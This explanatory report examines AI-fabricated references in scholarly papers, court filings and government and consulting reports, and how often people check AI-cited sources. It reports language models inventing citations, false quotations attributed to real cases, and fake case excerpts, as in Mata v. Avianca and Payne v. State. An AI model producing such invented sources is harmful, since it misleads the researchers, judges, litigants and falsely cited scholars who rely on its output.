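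Fabricated references are clearer evidence that an author didn't read a source than misprints or quotation errors are. An author who copied a misprint may have read the paper, and one who misdescribed a study may have read it badly, but nobody has read a work that doesn't exist. But unlike in a real planted-error trial, nobody recorded how many fabricated references went into the manuscripts.

### The largest audit

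*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit so far. The team, based mainly at Cornell University, collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and looked for each cited title in two databases of scholarly works, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%, and cleaning up badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest, and accepted a reference if they found a matching record or if several papers had cited a work with the same title.

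Because a failed search doesn't prove that a reference is fabricated, Zhao and colleagues looked at how the share of unmatched references changed over time. It stayed fairly steady from 2020 until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they treat that level as their method's error rate and count only the excess as fabricated. For example, if 1% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.4% in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% were fabricated, but they could not tell which ones.

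| Collection | Papers | References | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (preprints, mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (working papers in social science, law and the humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
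| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers, 10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. The total is less precise than it looks, because nearly two thirds of the August number comes from PubMed Central, and the researchers evidently scaled that part up from their sample.

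Most of the increase came from papers with only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. On SSRN, the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points. Spot checks are ineffective when each paper has only a few fabricated references. If one reference in a list of 40 is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up three at random has a 7.5% chance of finding it.

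Last authors on affected papers, who in many fields are the senior ones, had published less before 2023 than those on comparable papers, from 27% fewer papers in PubMed Central to 73% fewer on SSRN. Small teams also had higher rates of fabricated references than large ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that inexperienced authors know the literature less well and so find it harder to recognize a reference that doesn't exist. The names in the fabricated references may not help, because those that match real researchers tend to match prominent ones, with about 69% more publications than the people named in comparable real references.

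The excess could include real references that went unmatched because authors now cite more works that databases are slow to index. But the timing suggests that AI contributed, as does the finding that arXiv papers whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing have more unmatched references. Across arXiv's subfields, the correlation between estimated AI use and the rate of fabricated references is 0.44. This is moderate evidence, since the fields that adopted AI fastest may also cite the newest work.

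Other features of the method make the count too low. Language models often produce references with real titles and invented authors, and the method counts these as matched. It can also count a fabricated title as real if several papers have already cited it. Zhao and colleagues think their total is very likely a lower bound.

### What moderators and reviewers let through

Before a preprint appears on arXiv, moderators screen it with the help of software, but they do not audit its reference list. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found fabricated references at 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of the fabricated references in submissions passed moderation.

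The moderators kept out the other 21.2% by rejecting whole manuscripts, probably for other faults that often accompany careless use of AI, so they shouldn't be credited with catching the fabricated references. Moderation still did better than chance. If rejected manuscripts had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references and held 21.2% of the total, they held about 6% of all references. Rejecting a random 6% would have let through about 94% of the fabricated references, compared with the actual 78.8%. This assumes that the 4.5 and 21.2% figures cover the same period.

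Zhao and colleagues traced the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. They report that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints were still in the journal versions after peer review.

The 14.7% of references that disappeared between preprint and publication may have done so without anyone noticing they were fabricated, since authors add and drop references for many reasons when they revise a paper. If 10% of real references also disappear at this stage, then only about 5 of every 100 fabricated ones disappeared because they were fabricated. Some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, which a reviewer would have no reason to object to. If the analysis did not fully exclude them, the survival rate for references that really are fabricated is somewhat lower than 85.3%.

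More seriously, the comparison includes only accepted papers. Suppose a group of preprints contains 100 fabricated references. Reviewers notice 30 of them, and the journals reject the papers containing them. Of the other 70, 60 remain in the published versions. The survival rate among published papers would be 60/70, or 86%, even though only 60% of the original 100 were published. Zhao and colleagues' figure therefore describes accepted papers fairly, but it may make peer review as a whole look worse than it is. Some of the rejected papers would presumably go to another journal, with or without the fabricated references.

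A journal's prestige again gives readers only limited protection. Zhao and colleagues ranked the journals in PubMed Central by how often their papers become highly cited. The rate of fabricated references was markedly lower in the top tenth and markedly higher in the bottom tenth, but in between it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

### The audit in *The Lancet*

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 language models on biomedical references, published a second large audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team collected 126 million references from open-access papers in PubMed Central and could verify 97.1 million. For each of these, software looked up the reference's identifier, such as a DOI, and compared the record with the reference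 as printed. If the two disagreed, it searched for the title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team classed a reference as fabricated only if it appeared in none of them.

Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) puts the rate at about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers throughout 2023 and about 57 in early 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

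These last two measures are easy to confuse. One in 277 is 36 papers per 10,000, and those 36 papers contained the 57 references. *Whose Fault?*, a Chinese news article about false citations (Li and Mei, 2026), makes a quotation error by stating that 57 in 10,000 papers were affected.

Of the 2,810 papers, 2,564 had one or two fabricated references. The worst case that CIDRAP mentions is a 2025 paper about a surgical technique for rerouting urine, in which 18 of the 30 references that the team could check were fabricated. Each fabricated reference fitted the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. The fabrication rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. This matters because a few reviews can determine what later authors believe about the evidence, as happened in the myositis literature.

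Topaz's team thinks the sharp rise in fabricated references from mid-2024 fits the spread of chatbots, because biomedical papers usually take 100 to 200 days to get from submission to publication. But Zhao and colleagues found the same timing in preprints, which are posted without that delay. They suggest the rise came when AI tools began to search for and assemble citations by themselves. Topaz's team also names paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, as a possible cause. Two people were core authors of 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references on unrelated subjects.

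### Why the audits disagree

Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates differ by a factor of more than 25. The papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled there had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% in August 2025 works out to about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of that year.

A large part of the gap probably comes from the 29 million references that Topaz's team could not verify. The team's method starts from an identifier, and papers invented by a language model often have no working one. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argues that the most blatant cases are likely to be among the unverified references. The reader also cites a materials science article outside the audit's scope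 with at least nine apparent fabrications, including one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

The Lancet count is therefore best read as a minimum, though it includes some false alarms. The team puts its system's precision at 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged as fabricated were not. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the team had tested the system on 500 records but published too few details of its methods.

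Zhao and colleagues searched more widely but did not confirm each case. Smaller audits, in which people check every suspicious entry, suggest how many false alarms such a search can produce. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged 2,950 papers because a cited title did not closely match any database entry. The researchers checked these by hand and found a fabricated reference in only 295. Only about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a fabricated one, while most papers with four or more did. Subtracting a baseline removes most such false alarms, but only if they have not become more common since 2022.

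Sakai and colleagues found 20 affected papers in 2024 (0.28%) and 275 in 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six conferences, the share was 3.7%. They checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of these conferences, so the true share must be higher.

Xu and colleagues audited papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security from 2020 to 2025. Their software could not match 2,530 references, and after searching by hand, they judged 739 of these invalid. The invalid references appeared in 604 of the 56,381 papers, or 1.07%. That share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. More than half of the earlier period came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot be responsible for all the invalid references. Xu and colleagues also saw errors pass from one paper to another, as false references did long before chatbots.

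The most prominent audit covered NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. All but a few of the 53 contained only one or two. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) classified the 100 references. Three to five experts had reviewed each of the 53 papers, so at least 159 reviews had failed to get these references removed.

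Some of the fabricated NeurIPS references should have made reviewers suspicious just from reading the reference list. One listed its author as "Firstname Lastname", with a note that a link would follow, and another listed John Smith and Jane Doe. Others were much harder to spot. By Ansari's count, about a third had an identifier or link that belonged to a different, real paper.

Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero had also found 50 fabricated references in papers that reviewers had already read for ICLR, another large AI conference. According to Ansari, some of those papers had scores of 8 out of 10. Reviewers who miss a fabricated reference may still have judged the research correctly, but a high score is no evidence that they looked at the sources.

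Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) audited references in computing education, a smaller field, in *Testing Our Foundations*. They examined 113,588 references from 5,225 publications since 2021, and called a reference fabricated only if repeated searches found no such publication and the entry contained provably false details. At the field's main symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers were affected. Like Sakai and colleagues, they could check only part of the references by hand. One of their examples, from a related conference, cites a non-existent study of beginners' programming mistakes by "Andrew et al. Luxton-Reilly", a garbled form of the name of Andrew Luxton-Reilly, who helped carry out the audit.

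| Audit | Papers searched | What the researchers counted | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's audit in *The Lancet* | 2.5 million, biomedicine | Titles in no database, among references with an identifier | 0.04% in 2023, 0.22% in 2025, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381, AI and security | Titles with no close match after a search by hand | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
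| GPTZero, as classified by Ansari | 4,841, AI | References that staff could not verify | 1.1% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842, language technology | Works that do not exist, or entries with at least two key details wrong | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| Denny and colleagues | One symposium, computing education | Works that do not exist, in entries with provably false details | 2.3% in 2026 |

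The definitions give different results for references that mix real and invented details. One NeurIPS paper cited "MuSR", a real paper about testing how language models reason, but left out two of its authors, added another person and named the wrong conference and year. Ansari counts this among the 100 fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues would also count it as fabricated, since at least two key details are wrong. Zhao and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compare only titles, so they would accept it. Naboulsi would classify it as a citation error, because a reader could still identify the intended paper. Ansari puts 27 of the 100 mainly in this mixed group, although some of these also have false titles.

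The four hand-checked audits in computing agree fairly well despite these differences. In each, between 1% and 3% of recent papers had at least one fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues' rate for arXiv implies about 12 fabricated references per 100 papers in August 2025, several times as many as the hand-checked audits suggest. Both results could be right, because many arXiv papers never pass peer review and the hand-checked audits miss some cases. But some of the excess may be real works that are hard to find.

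Authors, reviewers and editors probably removed some fabricated references before publication, but these audits don't show how many. Denny and colleagues mention a researcher who came across many such references while reviewing for a large conference. A spokesperson for the publisher Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends articles with suspect references back to their authors. An audit could find a fabricated reference in 2% of published papers whether 3% or 20% of submissions had contained one.

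The data also end in early 2026 or before. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026), a list of links from late November, includes the headline that fabricated references "may be a thing of the past". Better models with search tools could well give authors fewer of them, and the published counts would then fall even if nobody checked more references than before.

### After publication

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Most of the papers were recent, and the science writer Avi Blizovsky (2026) reports in *The US Academies* that retracting a flawed paper now takes about three years. Publishers also cannot correct a fault that nobody has told them about. The 98.4% figure doesn't show how many of these papers readers had reported and how many had gone unnoticed.

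Blizovsky's article describes a report by a US National Academies panel, which recommended that journals resolve complaints about papers within 25 weeks. The academies postponed the report because the magazine *Science* found sources in it that appeared to be fabricated. The panel had strong reason to be careful with its references because it was writing about flawed papers, yet it took an outsider to notice the apparent fabrications.

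Few people whose names appear in fabricated references hear about it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes an exception in which the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* retracted an article and wrote to six scholars it had falsely cited. One of them, the Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, said she suspected that most such citations are never discovered.

### An author who checked and two who did not

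Topaz began his audit after a fabricated reference got into a manuscript of his own. He told the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal (Lin, 2026, *Is AI Creating a Research Crisis in Biomedicine?*). He studies AI and knew that chatbots invent references, so he checked all the references. After several rounds of revision and checking, the journal's editor questioned one that Topaz had missed, which the chatbot had inserted and which cited a work that did not exist. He told Bove (2026, *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*) that he felt deeply embarrassed.

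It is unclear from his account what went wrong. He may have checked every reference, including the fabricated one, and found it convincing. Or the chatbot may have added the entry while polishing a later draft, after he had checked the list. Authors who ask an AI tool only to improve their grammar may not expect the references to change, and checking an earlier draft does not catch references added later. Either way, the editor caught a fabrication that an alert expert had missed, so the case also shows the system working.

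In the other case, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary in September 2025 on immune tissue in the membranes around the aging brain, and retracted it in July 2026. According to Li and Mei, the commentary's two authors had a list of PubMed numbers, each of which identifies one paper, and asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn them into formatted references. The authors admitted that they did not check the result before submitting it. The commentary listed more than ten references, most of which do not appear in public databases. The authors had also used AI to make a figure, which broke the journal's rules.

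Anyone can find the correct entry from its PubMed number alone, and ordinary reference software can convert that number into a reference without a language model. Looking up the whole list would have taken perhaps 15 minutes. Neither the authors nor anyone at the journal did so successfully before publication, and the commentary stayed in print for nine months.

The case also suggests that an author can publish a fabricated reference after reading a real paper. These authors started with identifiers, so they presumably had real papers in mind and may have read them. The NeurIPS organizers similarly suggested to Fortune that some authors had given a language model a partial description of a work and asked for a formatted entry. In such cases, the claim in the text may be correct and well supported by a paper that readers can no longer identify. The published reference does show, however, that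 nobody successfully compared the finished list with the works themselves.

Some authors use a chatbot to check their references. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes a paper co-written by the editor-in-chief of the journal that published it. He said that the last two co-authors to edit the paper had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes, and that this had caused problems. The journal's software for detecting plagiarism and AI-generated text had found nothing wrong with the paper. Such software examines the wording, and a fabricated reference can be worded exactly like a real one.

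### False entries in the databases

Looking up a title is a reliable way to check that a work exists only if search engines list no fabricated works. Google Scholar also lists works that it has found only in reference lists, so a fabricated reference in a published paper can get its own entry. Zhao and colleagues counted references that they could not trace to any real publication but that already appeared in Google Scholar as references in other papers. The share of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections.

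An author who searches for one of these titles will find it, sometimes with several papers that cite it. An author in a hurry could miss that the entry leads to no text, take it as confirmation that the paper exists, and use the "Cite" button to copy it into another paper. Sakai and colleagues warn that some authors in their audit may have got false entries from Google Scholar or a reference manager in this way, so they oppose penalizing authors based on a false reference alone.

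One false reference in a NeurIPS paper may have come from an earlier preprint by other researchers. The reference cites a paper called "Neuralrgb-d", which does not exist. Ansari found the identical entry in the first version of the preprint, which the researchers later corrected. Ansari thinks a language model learned the entry from the preprint during training and reproduced it. A simpler possibility is that the NeurIPS authors, or a search tool they used, copied it from the preprint's reference list. We can't tell from the entry alone which of these happened.

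False entries weaken automatic checks as well. Zhao and colleagues' software accepts a title if several papers have cited it, which made sense when repeated citation was good evidence that an obscure work existed. As authors copy fabricated references from one another, the software will accept more of them. A stricter rule would reject more real works that the databases lack, such as old books and papers in small journals. The safest check is to open the work, or at least to find it on its publisher's site, which takes longer than searching for a title.

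## Fabricated sources in courts, government reports and consulting

A false reference in a journal article may never have consequences for the people who wrote it. In court, a lawyer who cites an earlier decision is asking a judge to follow it, the opposing lawyer can gain by showing that the decision doesn't exist, and the judge is responsible for the ruling. If high stakes make people check sources, courts should catch a much larger share of fabricated references than journals do.

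Anyone with access to a legal database can also easily check that a cited case exists. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" means page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, which prints decisions of the US federal appeals courts. A reader can look up that page and see which case is there.

### From the drafting lawyer to the judge

In 2023, a filing in a New York federal court cited that page for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a decision that ChatGPT had invented. The filing was part of *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit by Roberto Mata, who said that a serving cart had injured his knee on an Avianca flight. Judge Castel described in his sanctions order what each person involved had done.

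Steven Schwartz, who researched and wrote the filing, had always practised in state courts and was dealing with an unfamiliar federal question. He made the right check by searching for the full text of Varghese, but when he could not find it, he wrongly assumed that the case was unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. It is unclear whether he searched before the first filing or only before a later one.

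Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases. He trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. As Hardwig argued, such trust is reasonable if there is good reason to think somebody has seen the evidence. But there is no sign that LoDuca asked Schwartz about his research.

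The filing reached the court on 1 March. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers replied that they could not find most of the cited cases, and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Schwartz without reading it. Castel then searched for the cases himself, failed to find several, and ordered copies. He received excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. In one, a claim over a man's death turns into a complaint by a passenger denied boarding on an overbooked flight. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided Varghese confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

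The two lawyers did not start to admit the truth until 25 May. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, records a fine of $5,000. Even the lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm against sanctions listed three of the invented cases as authorities in their own brief, though they soon noticed and corrected the mistake.

### Opponents who looked

Avianca's lawyers took two weeks to expose the false citations. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion on 9 April 2026 that contained inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, noticed the errors within nine days. Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to the judge on 18 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy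 Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026).

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the oldest and most prestigious law firms in the United States, so it could have afforded to check. It listed about three dozen errors, and The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports that several were apparently invented passages attributed to real cases. These take more work to find than an invented case, because the opponent has to open the decision and search for the words. Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* adds that the firm then reviewed all its other filings in the matter and found more clerical errors but no more AI errors.

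Opposing lawyers can also be paid when they find fake citations. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations.

### Opponents who did not

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an employment case, the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases in the plaintiff's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but did not contain the quoted words. The defendants' lawyers answered the brief's arguments and apparently did not learn of the fabrications until the court raised them. The defendants won, and the court called the appeal frivolous, but it declined to award them legal fees, partly because they had not alerted it to the fabrications, according to ABA Journal's *More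 courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*.

The case shows that when opposing lawyers can defeat an argument without checking its sources, they have little to gain from checking them, and their client would have to pay for the time.

*Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, describes an appeal against the City of New York in which two lawyers had to explain why they hadn't pointed out errors in the other side's brief. One said he hadn't noticed that a legal standard in it was wrong. The other said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on a different issue. The blogger had at first thought that lawyers need not check every citation, since many support uncontroversial points.

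Until recently, lawyers seem not to have routinely checked an opponent's citations. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal that lawyers may have double-checked them only if they "seemed off or questionable" or did not concern routine points. Checking selectively saves time when the typical error is a careless mistake, but it can miss citations invented by a language model, which usually look normal.

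In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota case that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes at length, the opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed the cited cases. The judge did not discover that some of them did not exist until after the hearing, when she looked up the key cases to read them. She wrote that the court should not be "the last line of defense" against fictional cases. Her check would probably have missed an invented case cited on a minor point.

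*AI Hallucinations in Court*, a guide by the legal-software company Clio, describes a federal case in Mississippi in which both sides submitted filings with invented citations. On each side, out-of-state lawyers wrote the filing and local lawyers signed it. The court found the invented citations in both filings.

Checking citations can also be expensive. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, point out that the US federal courts' own document system charges by the page and that commercial databases can charge up to $100 per query. CourtListener, a free database, covers many decisions but not all, and 132 correct citations in their test set returned no result there. Someone who has no lawyer and relies on free sources therefore cannot safely treat a failed search as proof of fabrication.

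### Court orders that cite invented cases

If the opponent and the judge both miss a false citation, it can end up in the court's own order, because trial judges often ask one of the parties to draft the order they will sign.

This happened in a California dispute over a dog called Kyra. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody, and his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, refused. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) follows an invented case, "Marriage of Twigg", through the dispute:

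1. A blogger's article on Reddit described Twigg as an important California Supreme Court decision. A friend sent the article to Munoz.
2. Munoz cited the case in a declaration to the family court. Her lawyer and cousin, Roxanne Bonar, cited it in a letter to the other side.
3. Torres's lawyer replied to the declaration without noticing that the case was false.
4. After a hearing in September 2024, the court told Torres's lawyer to draft the order. The draft cited Twigg and another false case, and the court approved it.
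5. Torres appealed. Bonar cited both cases again, on the assumption, she later said, that somebody had already vetted citations in the court's official record.
6. Torres's side finally told the appeals court that the cases were invented, nearly a year or more after the hearing. Bonar insisted that they were real and supplied a false date and further false citations for Twigg.

The page given for Twigg belongs to a criminal case, so one search by either lawyer or the court would have exposed the citation. The citation was also central to the dispute, unlike the minor points that lawyers have some excuse for not checking. Torres's side seems to have checked it only after losing, when it had a reason to attack the order. The appeals court agreed that relying on invented cases was an error, but held that Torres had given up the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order.

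In *Citation Laundering*, Mixon (2026), an attorney at another district of the same court, uses the title phrase for the way fake cases gain legitimacy from real court documents. This resembles the copying of citations between journal articles, except that a judge's signature gives later readers a better reason to trust the citation.

A much more serious case reached the Supreme Court of Georgia in 2026. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years for murder and other crimes, had asked for a new trial. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write her briefs opposing the request and the draft of the order denying it, and did not check the citations. The trial court issued the order in September 2025. The order contained nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026).

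The justices questioned Leslie about this in March 2026, six months after the order. *DA's office given 10 days to explain made-up case law* (Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that she then had ten days to explain herself. Land says the court had to spend significant time on the discovery. The court cancelled the order and barred Leslie from appearing before it for six months.

With her career at risk, Leslie went back through her trial briefs and, in her explanation, reported twelve more cases that did not support her points. The court found that one of the twelve apparently did not exist, and that she had missed at least one other misused case.

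| Case | Who found the false citations | When |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* | Opposing lawyers | Two weeks after the filing |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | Opposing lawyers | Within nine days of the filing |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* | Appeals court | During the appeal |
| *Nuvola v. Wright* | Trial judge | After the hearing |
| *Torres Campos and Munoz* | The side that had drafted the order | Nearly a year or more after the hearing |
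| *Payne v. State* | State supreme court | Six months after the order |

Where the table names a court or judge, the fabricated source may have been found by a law clerk, a lawyer who helps a judge with research, but judges rarely specify this in their opinions. The cases are also too few and too unusual to show how often each side finds fabricated sources.

### What the number of known cases leaves out

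Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started his database of hallucinations in legal filings in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). In October about two thirds of the cases were from the United States (1,492 of 2,184), according to the legal-software company Vaquill. Charlotin told Robert that US coverage is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there, so the US share doesn't reliably show which country has the most false citations.

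Charlotin's database generally includes a case if a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It cannot include a false citation if nobody notices it, or if a lawyer withdraws it or the dispute settles before a judge writes about it.

The number of listed cases therefore depends on three unknown quantities: the number of cases with AI-invented material (F), the share in which somebody catches it (c), and the share of those that lead to a decision Charlotin finds and lists (r):

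listed cases = F × c × r

We can't tell from the 2,334 cases listed in the database how good courts are at catching false citations. Suppose that half of all catches reach the database. There would then have been about 5,800 cases with false citations if courts and opponents catch 80% of them, or about 47,000 if they catch 10%.

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* calculates that there is one documented AI hallucination for every 41,000 US cases filed since the start of 2023. It acknowledges that this leaves out false citations that nobody caught, and that most of those 41,000 cases may have involved no AI. Dividing by the number of lawsuits therefore gives only a lower limit on how common the problem is.

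The number of new cases is falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for roughly the first half of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, and does not consider false citations a major problem for the courts. Better tools are a plausible cause, but the number would also fall if judges grew tired of writing about false citations, or if the remaining errors were harder to spot. Recent decisions may take time to reach the database.

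Liu and colleagues were less optimistic in June. They gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 legal drafting tasks and looked up over 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% in the earliest versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Newer versions also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, so the 2026 models could still have caused a decline.

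Most known cases involve people without lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classes 64% of 100 British entries this way and 18% as involving lawyers. Lee, a barrister, warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors. People without lawyers may use chatbots more and be less able to check the results, but judges may also read their filings with more suspicion.

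### Reports with no opponent

Government reports and consultants' studies don't go before an opposing lawyer or a judge, as court filings do. In May 2025, the White House published a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again Commission, a group of senior officials under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later, the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the report's more than 500 sources did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes told the site that she had not written a paper the report credited to her. The Washington Post found that some of the report's web links contained marks that OpenAI's software leaves behind. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

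The commission issued the report under its own name, but journalists found the fabricated sources. They had good reason to check the report, because Kennedy's views on health were among the most disputed subjects in American politics. In effect, the report did have opponents, though none had a formal duty to read it.

Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian employment department on the computer system that penalizes people on unemployment benefits. According to the newsletter *Why do AI models hallucinate*, by dustincoledata, the A$439,000 report cited academic papers that did not exist, misspelled the name of federal judge Jennifer Davies, and attributed words to her that were not hers. Deloitte had a reputation to protect and the department was paying for the work, yet Deloitte delivered the report with these errors and the department accepted it.

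The newsletter dates the delivery to August 2025, but the Associated Press reported that the department had published the report in July. The faults became public in August because of Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney. He became suspicious when he saw a book credited to a colleague in law, because he had never heard of it and the title was outside her field. The false article under Williamson's name was discovered through similar luck. In October the department published a corrected version, and Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee.

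Two more of the large accounting and consulting firms withdrew reports in 2026. The newsletter Dustincoledata reports that EY did so in May, after 16 of 27 citations turned out to be fabricated, misattributed or broken, and that KPMG did so in June, after an outside analysis found that only 5 of 45 citations checked out. The firms were responsible for checking these reports because they were their own publications. A newsletter is weak evidence for the exact figures, and the figures combine fabricated sources with other faults, such as broken links, which can belong to real works. The withdrawal dates don't show how long readers had relied on the reports.

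### What an opponent adds

The known cases do not show that false citations are found sooner in court filings than in government or consulting reports. Opposing lawyers took up to two weeks to find them in the two quickest court cases, while journalists took one week to find those in the children's health report. The false citations in the Deloitte report were found within about two months, much sooner than those in Payne's case. These times cover only false citations that somebody found, so they leave out the slowest cases.

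An opponent probably raises the catch rate, if only because a court filing then has at least one reader who wants to find something wrong with it, which a consultant's report may not have. But the gain is smaller than if everyone checked independently. Suppose the opponent would catch 40% of false citations and the judge would also catch 40%. Working independently, they would together catch 1 − 0.6 × 0.6, or 64%. If the judge looks up citations only after the opponent has complained, they catch 40%.

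Real courts seem to lie somewhere in between. In the New York appeal, the presiding judge told one of the silent lawyers that "we rely on the bar so much in what we do", according to the exchange reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy. Bonar had relied on the court. The judges in *Noland*, *Nuvola* and *Payne* found false citations without the opponent's help, but the record leaves out cases in which no one noticed them.

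The threat of punishment does not stop every lawyer from filing unchecked citations. Sullivan & Cromwell filed its motion almost three years after the widely publicized fine in *Mata*. It is unknown how many lawyers the threat has made more careful, because there is no public record when a lawyer removes a false citation before filing.

Courts differ more clearly from journals in how they respond once someone has found a false citation. Georgia's supreme court cancelled the order in Payne's case seven weeks after questioning the prosecutor, while publishers had acted on hardly any of the biomedical papers that Topaz's team identified. The consulting firms and the White House also acted fairly quickly once the faults were public. A judge cannot properly base a ruling on a case that does not exist, and a firm in the news has clients to reassure, but a journal can leave a false reference in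 print for years with little harm to itself.

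## Whether people open the sources an AI gives them, and why they often do not

Often only the person who asked a chatbot a question can check its answer. Many chatbots include links in their answers, so that person can start checking with one click. Several research teams have measured how often people open these links.

### How often people click

The largest count of how often people open these sources comes from the Pew Research Center. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. In March 2025, they made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. About 18% of their searches produced an AI Overview, a summary written by Google's AI and shown above the search results. People clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1%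 of visits to pages that had one.

The true figure may be slightly higher, because the researchers collected the search pages in April, when some summaries may have cited different sources, and recorded at most three sources for each. Many searches need no checking. But people followed an ordinary search result on only 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They also ended their browsing session more often when there was a summary (26% against 16%), which suggests that many took it as their answer.

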